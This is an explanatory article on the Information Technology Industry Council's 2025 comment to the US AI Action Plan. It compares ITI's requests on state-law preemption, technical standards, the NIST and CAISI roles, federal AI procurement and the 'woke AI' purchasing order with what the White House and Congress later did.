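# The Information Technology Industry Council's 2025 Comment on the US AI Action Plan

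## The request for comments and ITI's reply

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is an American trade association of technology companies. In March 2025 it sent the federal government its recommendations for an AI Action Plan, a policy statement that President Donald Trump had ordered in January. ITI was responding to a request for information, a public notice in which an agency invites comments before it decides on a policy. Its filing was one of more than 10,000 responses and covered subjects including state AI laws and government procurement. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025 as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".

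### ITI and its members

ITI dates from 1916 and counts Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Jason Oxman (2026), the association's president and chief executive, told a House subcommittee a year after the filing that ITI represented 80 companies. Their business, on Oxman's description, runs from chip design and the tools for making chips, through advanced manufacturing, to data centers and consumer electronics. The chip designer Qualcomm is one of them, and ITI appears in Qualcomm's *Membership and Industry Affiliations*. (The similarly named ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank and a separate body.)

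Companies in a trade association like ITI are one another's suppliers, customers and sometimes rivals. A chip maker wants to sell processors in as many countries as possible. A cloud provider buys those processors and rents out computing time on them, and a software firm uses that time to run a product it sells, perhaps to a federal agency. A rule that helps one of these businesses may cost another money. An association has to consider these conflicts because it sends one letter on behalf of all the members who fund it, while a company writing to the government for itself can ignore them.

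The filing is therefore likely to favor requests that no member has reason to block, such as fewer conflicting rules, easier sales to the government, more trained workers, and better access to public data. It is also hard to tell why ITI left a subject out. Its members may not have cared about it, or they may have been unable to agree.

### From the executive order to the plan

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025. Three days earlier, in a separate order, he had revoked the Biden administration's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Order 14179 committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to develop a plan for doing so, as the law firm Mintz (2025) explained. The president's science and technology assistant, the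 White House "AI and Crypto Czar" and the National Security Advisor led the work.

The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 6 February. The foundation was acting for the National Coordination Office of Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), a federal computing research program. That office was collecting comments for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

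Comments went to the coordination office, by email or by post to an address in Alexandria, Virginia. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives that lobbies on many of the same subjects as ITI, addressed its letter of 11 March to the National Science Foundation at that address. This chain of offices has caused at least one mistake. MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*, a trade-press article on ITI's filing, says the comments went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB has a large part in the finished plan, as an agency with tasks to carry out.

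Respondents could write about any AI policy topic. OSTP suggested nearly twenty, which fall roughly into these groups:

- hardware and chips, data centers, and energy use;
- model development, open-source development, applications in business and government, and the explainability and assurance of model outputs;
- cybersecurity, data privacy and security, national security and defense;
- risks, regulation and governance, and technical and safety standards;
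- research, education and workforce, innovation and competition, and intellectual property;
- procurement, international collaboration, and export controls, the rules that restrict sales of certain technology abroad.

The list did not name state law, so a respondent who wanted to raise it had to do so under regulation and governance or add it as a separate topic.

Each institution could send one response of no more than 15 pages, due by 15 March. OSTP encouraged "concrete AI policy actions" but promised only to consider the comments. Every respondent had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the document in the plan "without attribution", which makes it hard for anyone outside the government to trace a line in the plan to a particular response.

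By 21 March Mintz had reported 8,755 comments. OSTP published the collection on 24 April, and the White House (2025) put the total at over 10,000, submitted over "a seven-week span", although the time from 6 February to 15 March is a little over five weeks. The government page where NITRD posted the responses gives the exact figure as 10,068, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. Most came from individuals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, professional associations, academics and governments below the federal level. ITI was in this group, which made up about 7.5 percent of the total.

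The plan came out on 23 July, essentially on schedule. It is 28 pages long, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) counts more than 90 federal policy actions in it. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Each pillar is a series of short problem statements, each followed by a list of recommended actions, many with a named lead agency, as the plain-text copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows. A typical entry assigns the Treasury to issue guidance on the tax treatment of AI training.

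The plan is not law. IAPP describes it as an advisory document with no direct authority over what agencies do, and notes that it does not include legislative priorities. Alongside it, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind federal agencies, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers and the export of American AI technology. When the White House included a request in the plan, it was therefore stating its intent. If only Congress could grant a request, the plan could offer at most a substitute.

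### What ITI asked for

This account of the filing relies on short quotations in MeriTalk's article rather than on the filing itself, so the filing's exact date, structure and length within the 15-page limit are not known here. MeriTalk covered the filing together with one from the Alliance for Digital Innovation (ADI), another industry group, and sometimes attributed a request to both without distinguishing between them. The article does not cover technical standards or export controls, so ITI's views on those subjects have to come from statements it made at other times and for other purposes.

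ITI's broadest request was for a "holistic framework to support both innovation and investment in the technology", which would also limit overregulation. "Holistic" could mean a single federal statute or a consistent set of agency policies. ITI wanted the administration to work with Congress, particularly on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. MeriTalk's opening line says both groups advocated "risk-based" regulation, but the passages it quotes on that point are ADI's, so they don't show that ITI took this position in March. ITI used similar language at other times and may well have done so then.

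ITI presented AI as a cybersecurity tool for defenders, able to "provide automated, adaptive, and scalable security solutions". It asked the government to deploy and support AI that detects threats, since attackers were also using AI. It also recommended support for cryptography and secure methods of training models to protect AI systems themselves from adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates a model's inputs or training data to make it fail.

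For the workforce, ITI requested education and reskilling programs, incentives for companies to develop their own AI talent, and cooperation between universities, industry and government to maintain a supply of trained people. MeriTalk reported that ITI and ADI took a joint position on federal data, calling for easier access to government datasets and better data governance through digitized records, standard formats and privacy protections. Both also asked for faster procurement of AI.

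ITI sent two later comments to the same White House office in 2025, and they are easy to confuse with this filing. The first answered a separate request about research. In April, the coordination office asked for ideas on a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, with a deadline of 29 May (NITRD NCO, 2025). *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* (Edwards, 2025) reports that ITI's May comment called for long-term research funding, work on AI agents and investment in shared computing for researchers. The two requests overlap somewhat, since the coordination office said it would also consider the March responses when it updated the research strategy.

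ITI's second comment came after the Action Plan and cannot have shaped it. One of the plan's first recommendations was that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and OSTP (2025) did so in September. Smith (2025) reports in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* that ITI replied in October with a comment on regulatory reform, which again sought a federal standard overriding state laws. The October comment is good evidence of what ITI wanted after reading the plan, but weaker evidence of what it wrote in March.

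### Comparing the filing with the plan

The White House fairly clearly adopted ITI's workforce request. It recommended that four agencies make AI skills a core aim of their education and training funds, and that the Labor Department use available money to retrain people who lose jobs to AI. The Treasury guidance mentioned above would let employers reimburse AI training tax-free, which is close to the incentive for companies that ITI sought.

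ITI and ADI had asked for digitized records and common formats across government. The White House took up federal data in a different form, focusing its section on datasets on scientific research and official statistics. It recommended secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department for work on restricted data, an online portal for finding uses of that data, and minimum quality standards for scientific data used in training models. These recommendations offer little to companies that want cleaner procurement or benefits records.

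The plan partly matches ITI's requests on cybersecurity. It includes a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on how to interpret AI systems, control them and make them robust against adversarial attack. That addresses ITI's concern about attacks on models, but through research rather than the training safeguards ITI named. ITI's phrase "holistic framework" is too vague to judge whether the plan provides one. The plan does not contain a statute, if that is what ITI meant, but it is arguably a coordinated federal policy.

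Even a close match is weak evidence of ITI's influence, because other commenters made many of the same requests. IAPP found requests for AI education throughout the comments, and Amazon and Google were among those asking for reskilling. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Microsoft wanted skills training, access to data and attention to the cybersecurity of AI applications, which make up most of ITI's general list. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* found that company submissions shared a wish for consistent rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, and The Hill reported that the Consumer Technology Association wanted the same. Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape* found that access to data and voluntary standards came up across the responses it reviewed.

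Several of these organizations said that the plan reflected their recommendations. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes statements from Anthropic, which said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP, and from the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors, which was pleased to find several of its recommendations in the plan. TechNet (2025) said that many of its March recommendations were in the final version. They may all be right about the resemblance, but they cannot all have been the decisive influence. An official who read the same request in two hundred letters would probably struggle to say which one mattered.

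The number of commenters who raised an issue did not determine whether the plan addressed it. According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised copyright, but the plan does not mention it. Organizations frequently requested a federal privacy law, which is also missing. Few organizations had made opposition to "woke AI" a priority, yet it became a prominent part of the plan. The administration appears to have taken from the comments what suited a program it already had.

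The White House may also have influenced ITI. Trump had announced a deregulatory course in January, before ITI wrote its comment, and ITI appealed openly to "the Administration's stated goals" in the filing. Lobbyists have reason to ask for what officials already favor, so some of the agreement between the filing and the plan may come from ITI fitting its requests to the White House's position. This would produce the same overlap as the White House following ITI's advice.

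Better evidence of influence would be a request with a mechanism or wording that only ITI had proposed, or an official's account of where an item in the plan came from. The passages MeriTalk quoted contain no request that is obviously unique to ITI. In the statement the White House reproduced, Oxman praised the plan's approach to energy, exports and AI adoption but did not credit ITI's filing for any of it.

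## State AI laws: preemption or funding pressure

### ITI's case for a federal law

By March 2025, Congress had passed no general AI law, and state legislatures had begun writing their own. MeriTalk, which quotes this part of ITI's filing, gives Colorado and Utah as examples. ITI warned of "a risk that a tidal wave of state legislative activity" would undermine the administration's aims of avoiding overregulation and promoting American technology. It therefore asked the administration to work with Congress on federal regulation that would preempt state law.

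This is an odd request to make of a deregulatory president, because it would lead to more federal law. ITI probably reasoned that repealing federal rules wouldn't limit state regulation, and could increase it if states decided to fill the gap. A state can regulate AI within its borders unless federal law prevents it, and a company that sells one product nationwide has to satisfy every state where it has customers, so the strictest state may end up setting the terms for everyone. Companies might therefore still face heavy regulation even if Trump canceled every Biden-era AI policy. The intermediate steps are a reconstruction, because MeriTalk quotes ITI's warning and reports its conclusion but gives little of the reasoning that connects them.

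The seriousness of the threat depends on what laws the states were passing. MeriTalk calls the Colorado and Utah laws "narrowly tailored". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) describes Colorado's as comprehensive, and adds that states had legislated on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency. Several broad laws with conflicting duties might defeat a national policy, but a few narrow ones probably would not.

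MeriTalk's quotations do not cover how much state law ITI wanted preempted or what federal rules it wanted instead. Congress could bar states from enforcing any law aimed at AI, or only laws on how developers build models. It could also set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Of the two, only a ceiling fits ITI's complaint, because companies would still face different rules in different states under a floor. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* found that other business respondents also preferred federal legislation to a patchwork of state laws.

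### The 2025 moratorium

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Federal law here includes statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them, but not a president's policy plan. An agency can sometimes displace state rules in its own field, but no agency has a general mandate over AI, so ITI needed Congress to preempt state AI laws across the board. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

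Within months of the filing, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority only if its provisions concern the budget, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin was somewhat larger than the actual opposition, since Ted Cruz, the provision's main backer in the Senate, voted for removal once defeat was clear.

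ITI had asked for a federal law that would both regulate AI and stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped state enforcement without creating any federal regulation, so a senator could vote against it and still support a national standard.

### What the Action Plan offered

The White House published the Action Plan three weeks after the Senate vote. The plan does not ask Congress to preempt state law. Its section on red tape, which AGORA reproduces, sets out a general position and two actions.

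The AI Action Plan recommends that the federal government withhold AI-related funding from states whose "burdensome" AI regulations would waste it. It also recommends leaving states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not restrict innovation too much. The plan does not define "prudent" or assign an official to decide which laws qualify.

Under the first action, OMB is to work with agencies that run discretionary funding programs related to AI, meaning programs in which the agency has some choice over who receives the money. Those agencies should consider a state's AI "regulatory climate" when they make awards, and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". Both steps must be "consistent with applicable law".

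The second action is for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934. The FCC regulates broadcasting, telephone and other communications networks. If it found interference, it could try to preempt the state rule, but only within the powers the act gives it.

The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* describes the funding provision as an endorsement of using federal fiscal power to pressure states. It is hard to tell how much pressure the provision would create. The action is narrower than the general position above it, because an agency has to connect a state's rules to the success of a particular award. Legal limits may also explain this requirement. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking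 age below 21, but it required funding conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Congress wrote the condition in that case, whereas an agency adding its own condition also needs a statute that allows it.

### Colorado's law under each approach

Colorado's AI Act shows how much the two approaches differ. The version passed in 2024, which was the law when ITI wrote, covers "high-risk" systems, which make or play a substantial part in decisions about matters like jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses that use these systems must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The state attorney general enforces the act. Legislators have reopened it since ITI wrote, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

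If an employer in Denver buys software from a California company to screen job applicants, the California company has to document the system's known risks and limits. The employer has to assess the system's impact and tell applicants that it is in use. If the software contributes to a rejection, the employer must give the applicant reasons and a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal.

Suppose Congress passes a statute barring states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. Colorado's attorney general could no longer sue under the state's act, and both companies could drop the assessments and notices unless the federal statute imposed similar duties. The rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary employment discrimination law, but would find it harder to learn that software had played a part. If Congress preempted only state rules on building the most advanced models, little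 would change in Denver, because Colorado's act mostly covers how businesses use AI in decisions.

The plan's funding condition leaves the duties of the employer and the software company unchanged. It affects third parties, such as a Colorado agency applying for a federal grant to process benefit claims with AI. The federal agency might decide that Colorado's assessments would slow the project and award less money. If the grant were for teaching AI skills in community colleges, the federal agency would struggle to explain how Colorado's act would interfere with the project. The FCC's review would probably not help the companies either, since screening job applicants is not a communications service.

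For ITI's purposes, the funding condition is a weak substitute for preemption because it works only if Colorado's legislators decide that the lost money matters more than the law. Until they do, the companies ITI represents get no relief, and grant applicants who neither wrote the act nor sell AI lose funding. A state that receives few such grants, or doesn't mind losing them, can ignore the condition.

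### Protections and compliance costs

Consumer and civil rights groups object that preemption removes protections people already have without replacing them. The Denver applicant would lose the notice and the appeal as soon as a preemption statute with no federal replacement took effect, and a replacement might take years or never come. The American Action Forum reports a related argument that states should be free to serve as "laboratories of democracy", testing rules before they apply nationwide. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

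The states' defense of their role does not closely follow party lines. Utah, which has a Republican legislature, has an AI law. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Governors Association called for a federal framework to address national risks, with states left to protect consumers, workers and children. Under that division, Colorado would have a good claim to keep its act.

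The industry's reply is mainly about cost. In its October 2025 comment to OSTP, ITI counted more than 1,000 state AI bills introduced that year and blamed them for "regulatory fragmentation" and rising compliance costs, according to Kristen Smith. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, made the argument on behalf of "businesses of every size" in a December statement quoted in MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). The point about size has some force, because a ten-person software company can't pay lawyers to follow fifty legislatures the way a large cloud provider can. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) shows another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), still arguing for a single rulebook the following year.

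The figure of 1,000 counts bills introduced, and most state bills never become law. Companies pay people to track bills that fail, but this costs far less than redesigning a product to comply with one that passes. A better measure would be the number of enacted laws whose requirements differ enough that one compliance program cannot satisfy them all. Neither Smith's account of the comment nor MLex's summary of Oxman's statement includes that number or an estimate in dollars.

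The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Compliance costs are a reason to have one set of rules, but they don't determine how strict those rules should be. A national law as strict as Colorado's would end the patchwork and address much of the consumer groups' complaint. It is unclear whether ITI's members would accept such a law. In October ITI said it wanted a "risk-based" standard, but Colorado's act is also risk-based in the sense that it applies only to high-risk systems.

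Even with a strict national law, Congress would have to choose between a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, and a ceiling, which doesn't. A floor would let states respond to new harms while Congress debated, but companies would still face different rules in different states. A ceiling would give companies uniform rules, but everyone would have to wait for Congress to act whenever the technology changed in ways the law didn't cover.

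### From the October comment to the March 2026 framework

ITI's public statement on the Action Plan in July did not mention state law, but its October comment returned to the subject. In answer to OSTP's question about federal regulations, ITI listed conflicting federal rules, outdated privacy and copyright frameworks, and older guidance on managing model risk. It also listed state laws as an obstacle and urged the administration to work with Congress on a federal standard that preempts them. The request was much the same as in March, but ITI added a count of bills and the words "unified" and "risk-based."

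Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language. Supporters tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, but failed in early December. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* describes the executive order that followed as a change of course after this defeat.

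In a statement on 10 December, the day before Trump signed the order, Oxman urged Trump and Congress to establish "a clear, preemptive national framework". Trump could supply only part of that. The order announced a policy of having a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that were inconsistent with it. *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, by the Skadden lawyers Simon, Levi and colleagues (2025), explains these provisions and notes that they raise complex constitutional issues. One difficulty is that the department has to show that each state law it challenges conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, not just with the president's policy. It could argue, for instance, that a state is unduly burdening interstate commerce.

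Trump's order also took the plan's funding condition further by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. The Senate had removed the same kind of condition from the budget bill in July. The order cited Colorado's act as an example of an onerous law, on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might lead models to give false answers. After that, the administration seemed very unlikely to accept the act as "prudent".

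The order had White House advisers prepare a recommendation to Congress for the statute itself. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the order required the recommendation to exempt state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure, and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, with room to add other topics. Goodwin's list does not include laws on private hiring or lending.

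The White House released the resulting legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes its central sentence on the states, which begins "Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". A year after ITI's filing, the administration was formally asking Congress for the preemption ITI had wanted it to seek. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework is a set of nonbinding recommendations. They describe its preemption as "targeted" and say the framework also includes cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability.

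The federal rules that would replace state law were comparatively light. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) reports that the framework included no new AI regulator and no detailed audit mandates. The White House also did not adopt Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal to repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. The framework would presumably appeal to a trade association worried about overregulation, but it offered little to replace any state protections that would be lost.

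When Mike Flynn testified for ITI before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, he did not ask for preemption or mention the March framework, although he supported more than a dozen bills by number (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He did warn that regulating AI models affects cloud companies, data center plans and the chip market, so overly broad measures aimed at one part of the industry can have unintended effects elsewhere. The hearing was about economic competition, and most of Flynn's requests concerned trade, chips and energy, so the omission probably doesn't mean that ITI had lost interest.

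### Federal legislation in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a general AI law or preempted the states' laws. A week before Flynn testified, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years instead of the moratorium's ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The time limit is a compromise of sorts, since states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing further, but companies would have trouble planning around it.

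By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much stricter federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block models it considered unsafe. The draft is closer in structure to ITI's original request than the moratorium was, because it combines federal regulation with preemption. But ITI had justified preemption as a way to avoid overregulating AI, and a federal power to block a product's release is more intrusive than anything in Colorado's act.

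In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Congress was weighing a federal floor and that the industry had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut. By then, Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard along with tougher oversight. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced.

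ITI published its own proposal, *ITI Outlines New Federal Frontier AI Safety Framework* (ITI, 2026), on 7 December. It offered the incoming Congress a "unified regulatory approach" to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. This is a large change in emphasis from ITI's warning about overregulation in March 2025, and a Democratic Congress may be more willing to accept a safety framework. The proposal would not necessarily solve the problem ITI started with. Most of the companies subject to Colorado's act use AI to hire, lend or insure and will never build a frontier model. A federal law that regulated only frontier developers would leave these companies under state rules unless Congress also preempted state laws well beyond frontier development.

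## Technical standards and government purchasing

### ITI's position on standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of building, describing or measuring something, such as a file format that lets a model trained in one program run in another. Private organizations write most American standards. They produce voluntary consensus standards in committees open to companies and other interested parties, and nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, takes part in this work and also publishes its own guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST released the framework in January 2023 after a request for information and several public drafts and workshops. Biometric Update's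 *White House AI Action Plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance* calls this process consensus-driven.

MeriTalk's article on the filing does not cover standards directly, and the closest request it reports is that regulators align their approaches with industry best practices. The article attributes this request jointly to ITI and ADI, the other industry group it covers. ITI was more specific on other occasions.

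In July 2019, NIST was drafting a plan for federal work on AI standards. ITI's *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) praised NIST's emphasis on industry-led, voluntary, consensus-based international standards. ITI urged agencies to keep relying on OMB Circular A-119, which directs them to use such standards instead of writing their own where that is practical. It wanted the government to modify existing standards before developing competing ones. It also proposed a coordination board led by the Commerce Department, because agencies often lacked the money to give standards committees good input.

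ITI wrote that nobody should treat standardization as "a venue for achieving national advantage". It measured leadership by the ability to reach consensus and get good standards adopted, not by how many committee posts a country held.

ITI took much the same position before and after its Action Plan comment. In an earlier response to NIST under Biden's AI order, it recommended that the agency work with international partners on a risk framework for generative AI and match evaluations and audits to the level of risk (Potomac Officers Club, *ITI Responds to NIST's Call for Safe AI Development, Use Recommendations*). ITI's May 2025 comment on research, which Edwards summarized, again discussed international standards bodies and NIST's framework, as well as the international network of AI safety institutes. Mitchell (2025) reported in *ITI proposes national AI strategy* that by November ITI was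 citing existing frameworks and industry leadership on standards as a basis for national policy on AI agents.

ITI probably wanted something similar in March 2025. In the same consultation, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, explicitly asked for standards that are "voluntary, harmonized, flexible" and encouraged the use of NIST's framework, according to Biometric Update.

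### NIST and CAISI in the Action Plan

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month later the White House gave CAISI and NIST a long list of tasks in its AI Action Plan, a copy of which is available from AGORA.

Several of NIST's tasks fit ITI's preference for standards developed with industry. NIST is to bring together companies, researchers and public bodies in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. It is also to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own work, and to work with AI and cybersecurity companies on standards for responding to AI failures. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the private body that coordinates standards work in the United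 States. Its *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) connects the sector standards to a complaint in the plan that unclear governance and risk standards are slowing adoption.

CAISI's main job is evaluation. It is to test, with frontier model developers, whether their systems could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It is also to look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) put the national security evaluations first among the plan's promising recommendations. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), another trade group, described them as "emboldening" CAISI in its July newsletter. SIIA (2025) also welcomed the larger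 role for measurement science at NIST.

The plan gives CAISI no power to make a developer submit a model or to stop a release, so testing of American models remains voluntary. That may change, because the White House also wrote that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. If a bank regulator began asking for test results, for example, a bank's software supplier would have little choice but to produce them.

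The White House also told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. It is uncertain how much this would change the framework, which guides organizations through four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST could delete the disputed terms without changing that structure. SIIA took the instruction to mean that the framework would survive "albeit with some changes". In *Trump's Plan for AI*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, questioned whether the framework specifically refers to misinformation. Critics cited by Biometric Update worry about fairness and human rights. Their concern has a basis in the text, since NIST lists managing harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A company that follows the revised framework might test less carefully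 for unequal error rates between groups, although discrimination law would still apply to it.

The change itself is easier to reconcile with ITI's 2019 position than the way the White House ordered it. NIST developed the 2023 text through public consultation, but the White House decided on these deletions before NIST had consulted anyone about them. A later president could order the terms restored in the same way. Companies that build their internal procedures around a framework want it to stay fairly stable, and foreign companies have less reason to adopt one that changes with American elections.

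NIST (2026) was still promoting an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to international standards in a March 2026 presentation. It does not appear to have published the revised framework.

ITI's support for CAISI became explicit in Mike Flynn's Senate testimony of June 2026. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that set up cooperation between developers, the government and other partners on the cybersecurity effects of frontier models. Flynn asked Congress to build on the order by codifying CAISI and increasing its funding, and credited the center with "critical work" in assessing frontier models and developing standards for AI security. Codifying CAISI would establish it by statute, so a future administration could not close it or change its purpose on its own authority.

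ITI warns against overregulation, but it also wants CAISI to be a permanent government testing office. CAISI offers companies technical expertise and a single federal contact without requiring a license, and ITI's members would probably prefer that to separate tests designed by several regulators.

### Faster purchasing

ITI and ADI both asked the government to streamline AI procurement. They argued that this would lead agencies to adopt new products sooner and more emerging technology companies to take part. In MeriTalk's account, only ADI named a mechanism, supporting the use of micro-purchases and simplified acquisition thresholds, which allow lighter procedures for small orders. In March 2025, the general limits were $10,000 for a micro-purchase and $250,000 for simplified acquisition. Smith reports that ITI's October 2025 comment again called for modernized procurement practices and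 streamlined acquisition.

OMB changed the rules for buying AI after ITI filed its comment and before the Action Plan was released. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, OMB gave agencies 270 days to update their internal procedures for acquiring AI and promised buying guides within 100 days, according to the National Law Review. The memo favored AI developed and produced in the United States. It did not cover ordinary commercial products containing AI, such as word processors.

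In the plan, the White House added an "AI procurement toolbox", which the General Services Administration (GSA) would run. GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. The toolbox should let any agency choose easily among several models that comply with privacy, data governance and transparency laws. Agencies should also be able to adapt a model to their own purposes and see a catalog of how other agencies use AI. A separate GSA program would help agencies transfer AI capabilities to one another. The plan also recommends requiring agencies, as far as practicable, to give every employee whose work could benefit access to frontier language models and training in using them.

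These measures provide much of what ITI requested. The toolbox could save each agency from repeating the same search, and the requirement on staff access would increase demand. However, the plan does not raise the dollar thresholds that interested ADI or rewrite the general rules on competition and contracting, so an agency that quickly finds a suitable model could still spend months on the contract.

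### The ideological bias rule

The White House's AI Action Plan recommends that the government buy frontier language models only from developers who make sure their systems are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". On the day the plan was released, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, to carry this out. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that agencies buy.

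The first principle, truth-seeking, is that a model should prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives DEI as an example of ideological dogma, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had called DEI the order's main target.

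The administration's reason is that the government is acting as a customer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be slow to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace" but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's image generator did in 2024 when it depicted the American founders and Nazi soldiers as Black. Most people would agree that a history office should not buy such a tool.

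Critics object that the rule requires officials to judge political content. An expert quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) said the order's ambiguity "pulls all the power to decide what's acceptable into the administration". R Street, a free-market think tank that otherwise praised much of the Action Plan, also warned of government overreach. A commentary in Lawfare questioned whether the administration would apply the rule evenly. Its author belonged to a coalition that had told OMB that buying Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would violate the order's neutrality requirement.

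Defenders reply that the order lets companies decide what their models produce. One of them, in a news story that FIPA reposted as *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, stressed that the order prohibits only the intentional encoding of partisan or ideological judgments. This is a fair reading of the neutrality principle, but it is less convincing for truth-seeking, which concerns the quality of a model's answers and requires someone to decide what counts as accurate on a disputed subject.

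The distinction between buying and regulating also depends on how companies build their products. A developer that can cheaply make a separate version for the government can leave its private customers unaffected, but if it sells one model to everyone, a condition in a federal contract may affect the answers that millions of other people receive.

ITI does not appear to have responded publicly to the order, although the rule directly affects some of its largest members. According to the same story, OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed ChatGPT was already consistent with the directive, and Microsoft declined to comment. Flynn's testimony names both companies as ITI members. Companies that sell to the government had an obvious reason to avoid arguing with it publicly, and ITI may have stayed quiet for the same reason.

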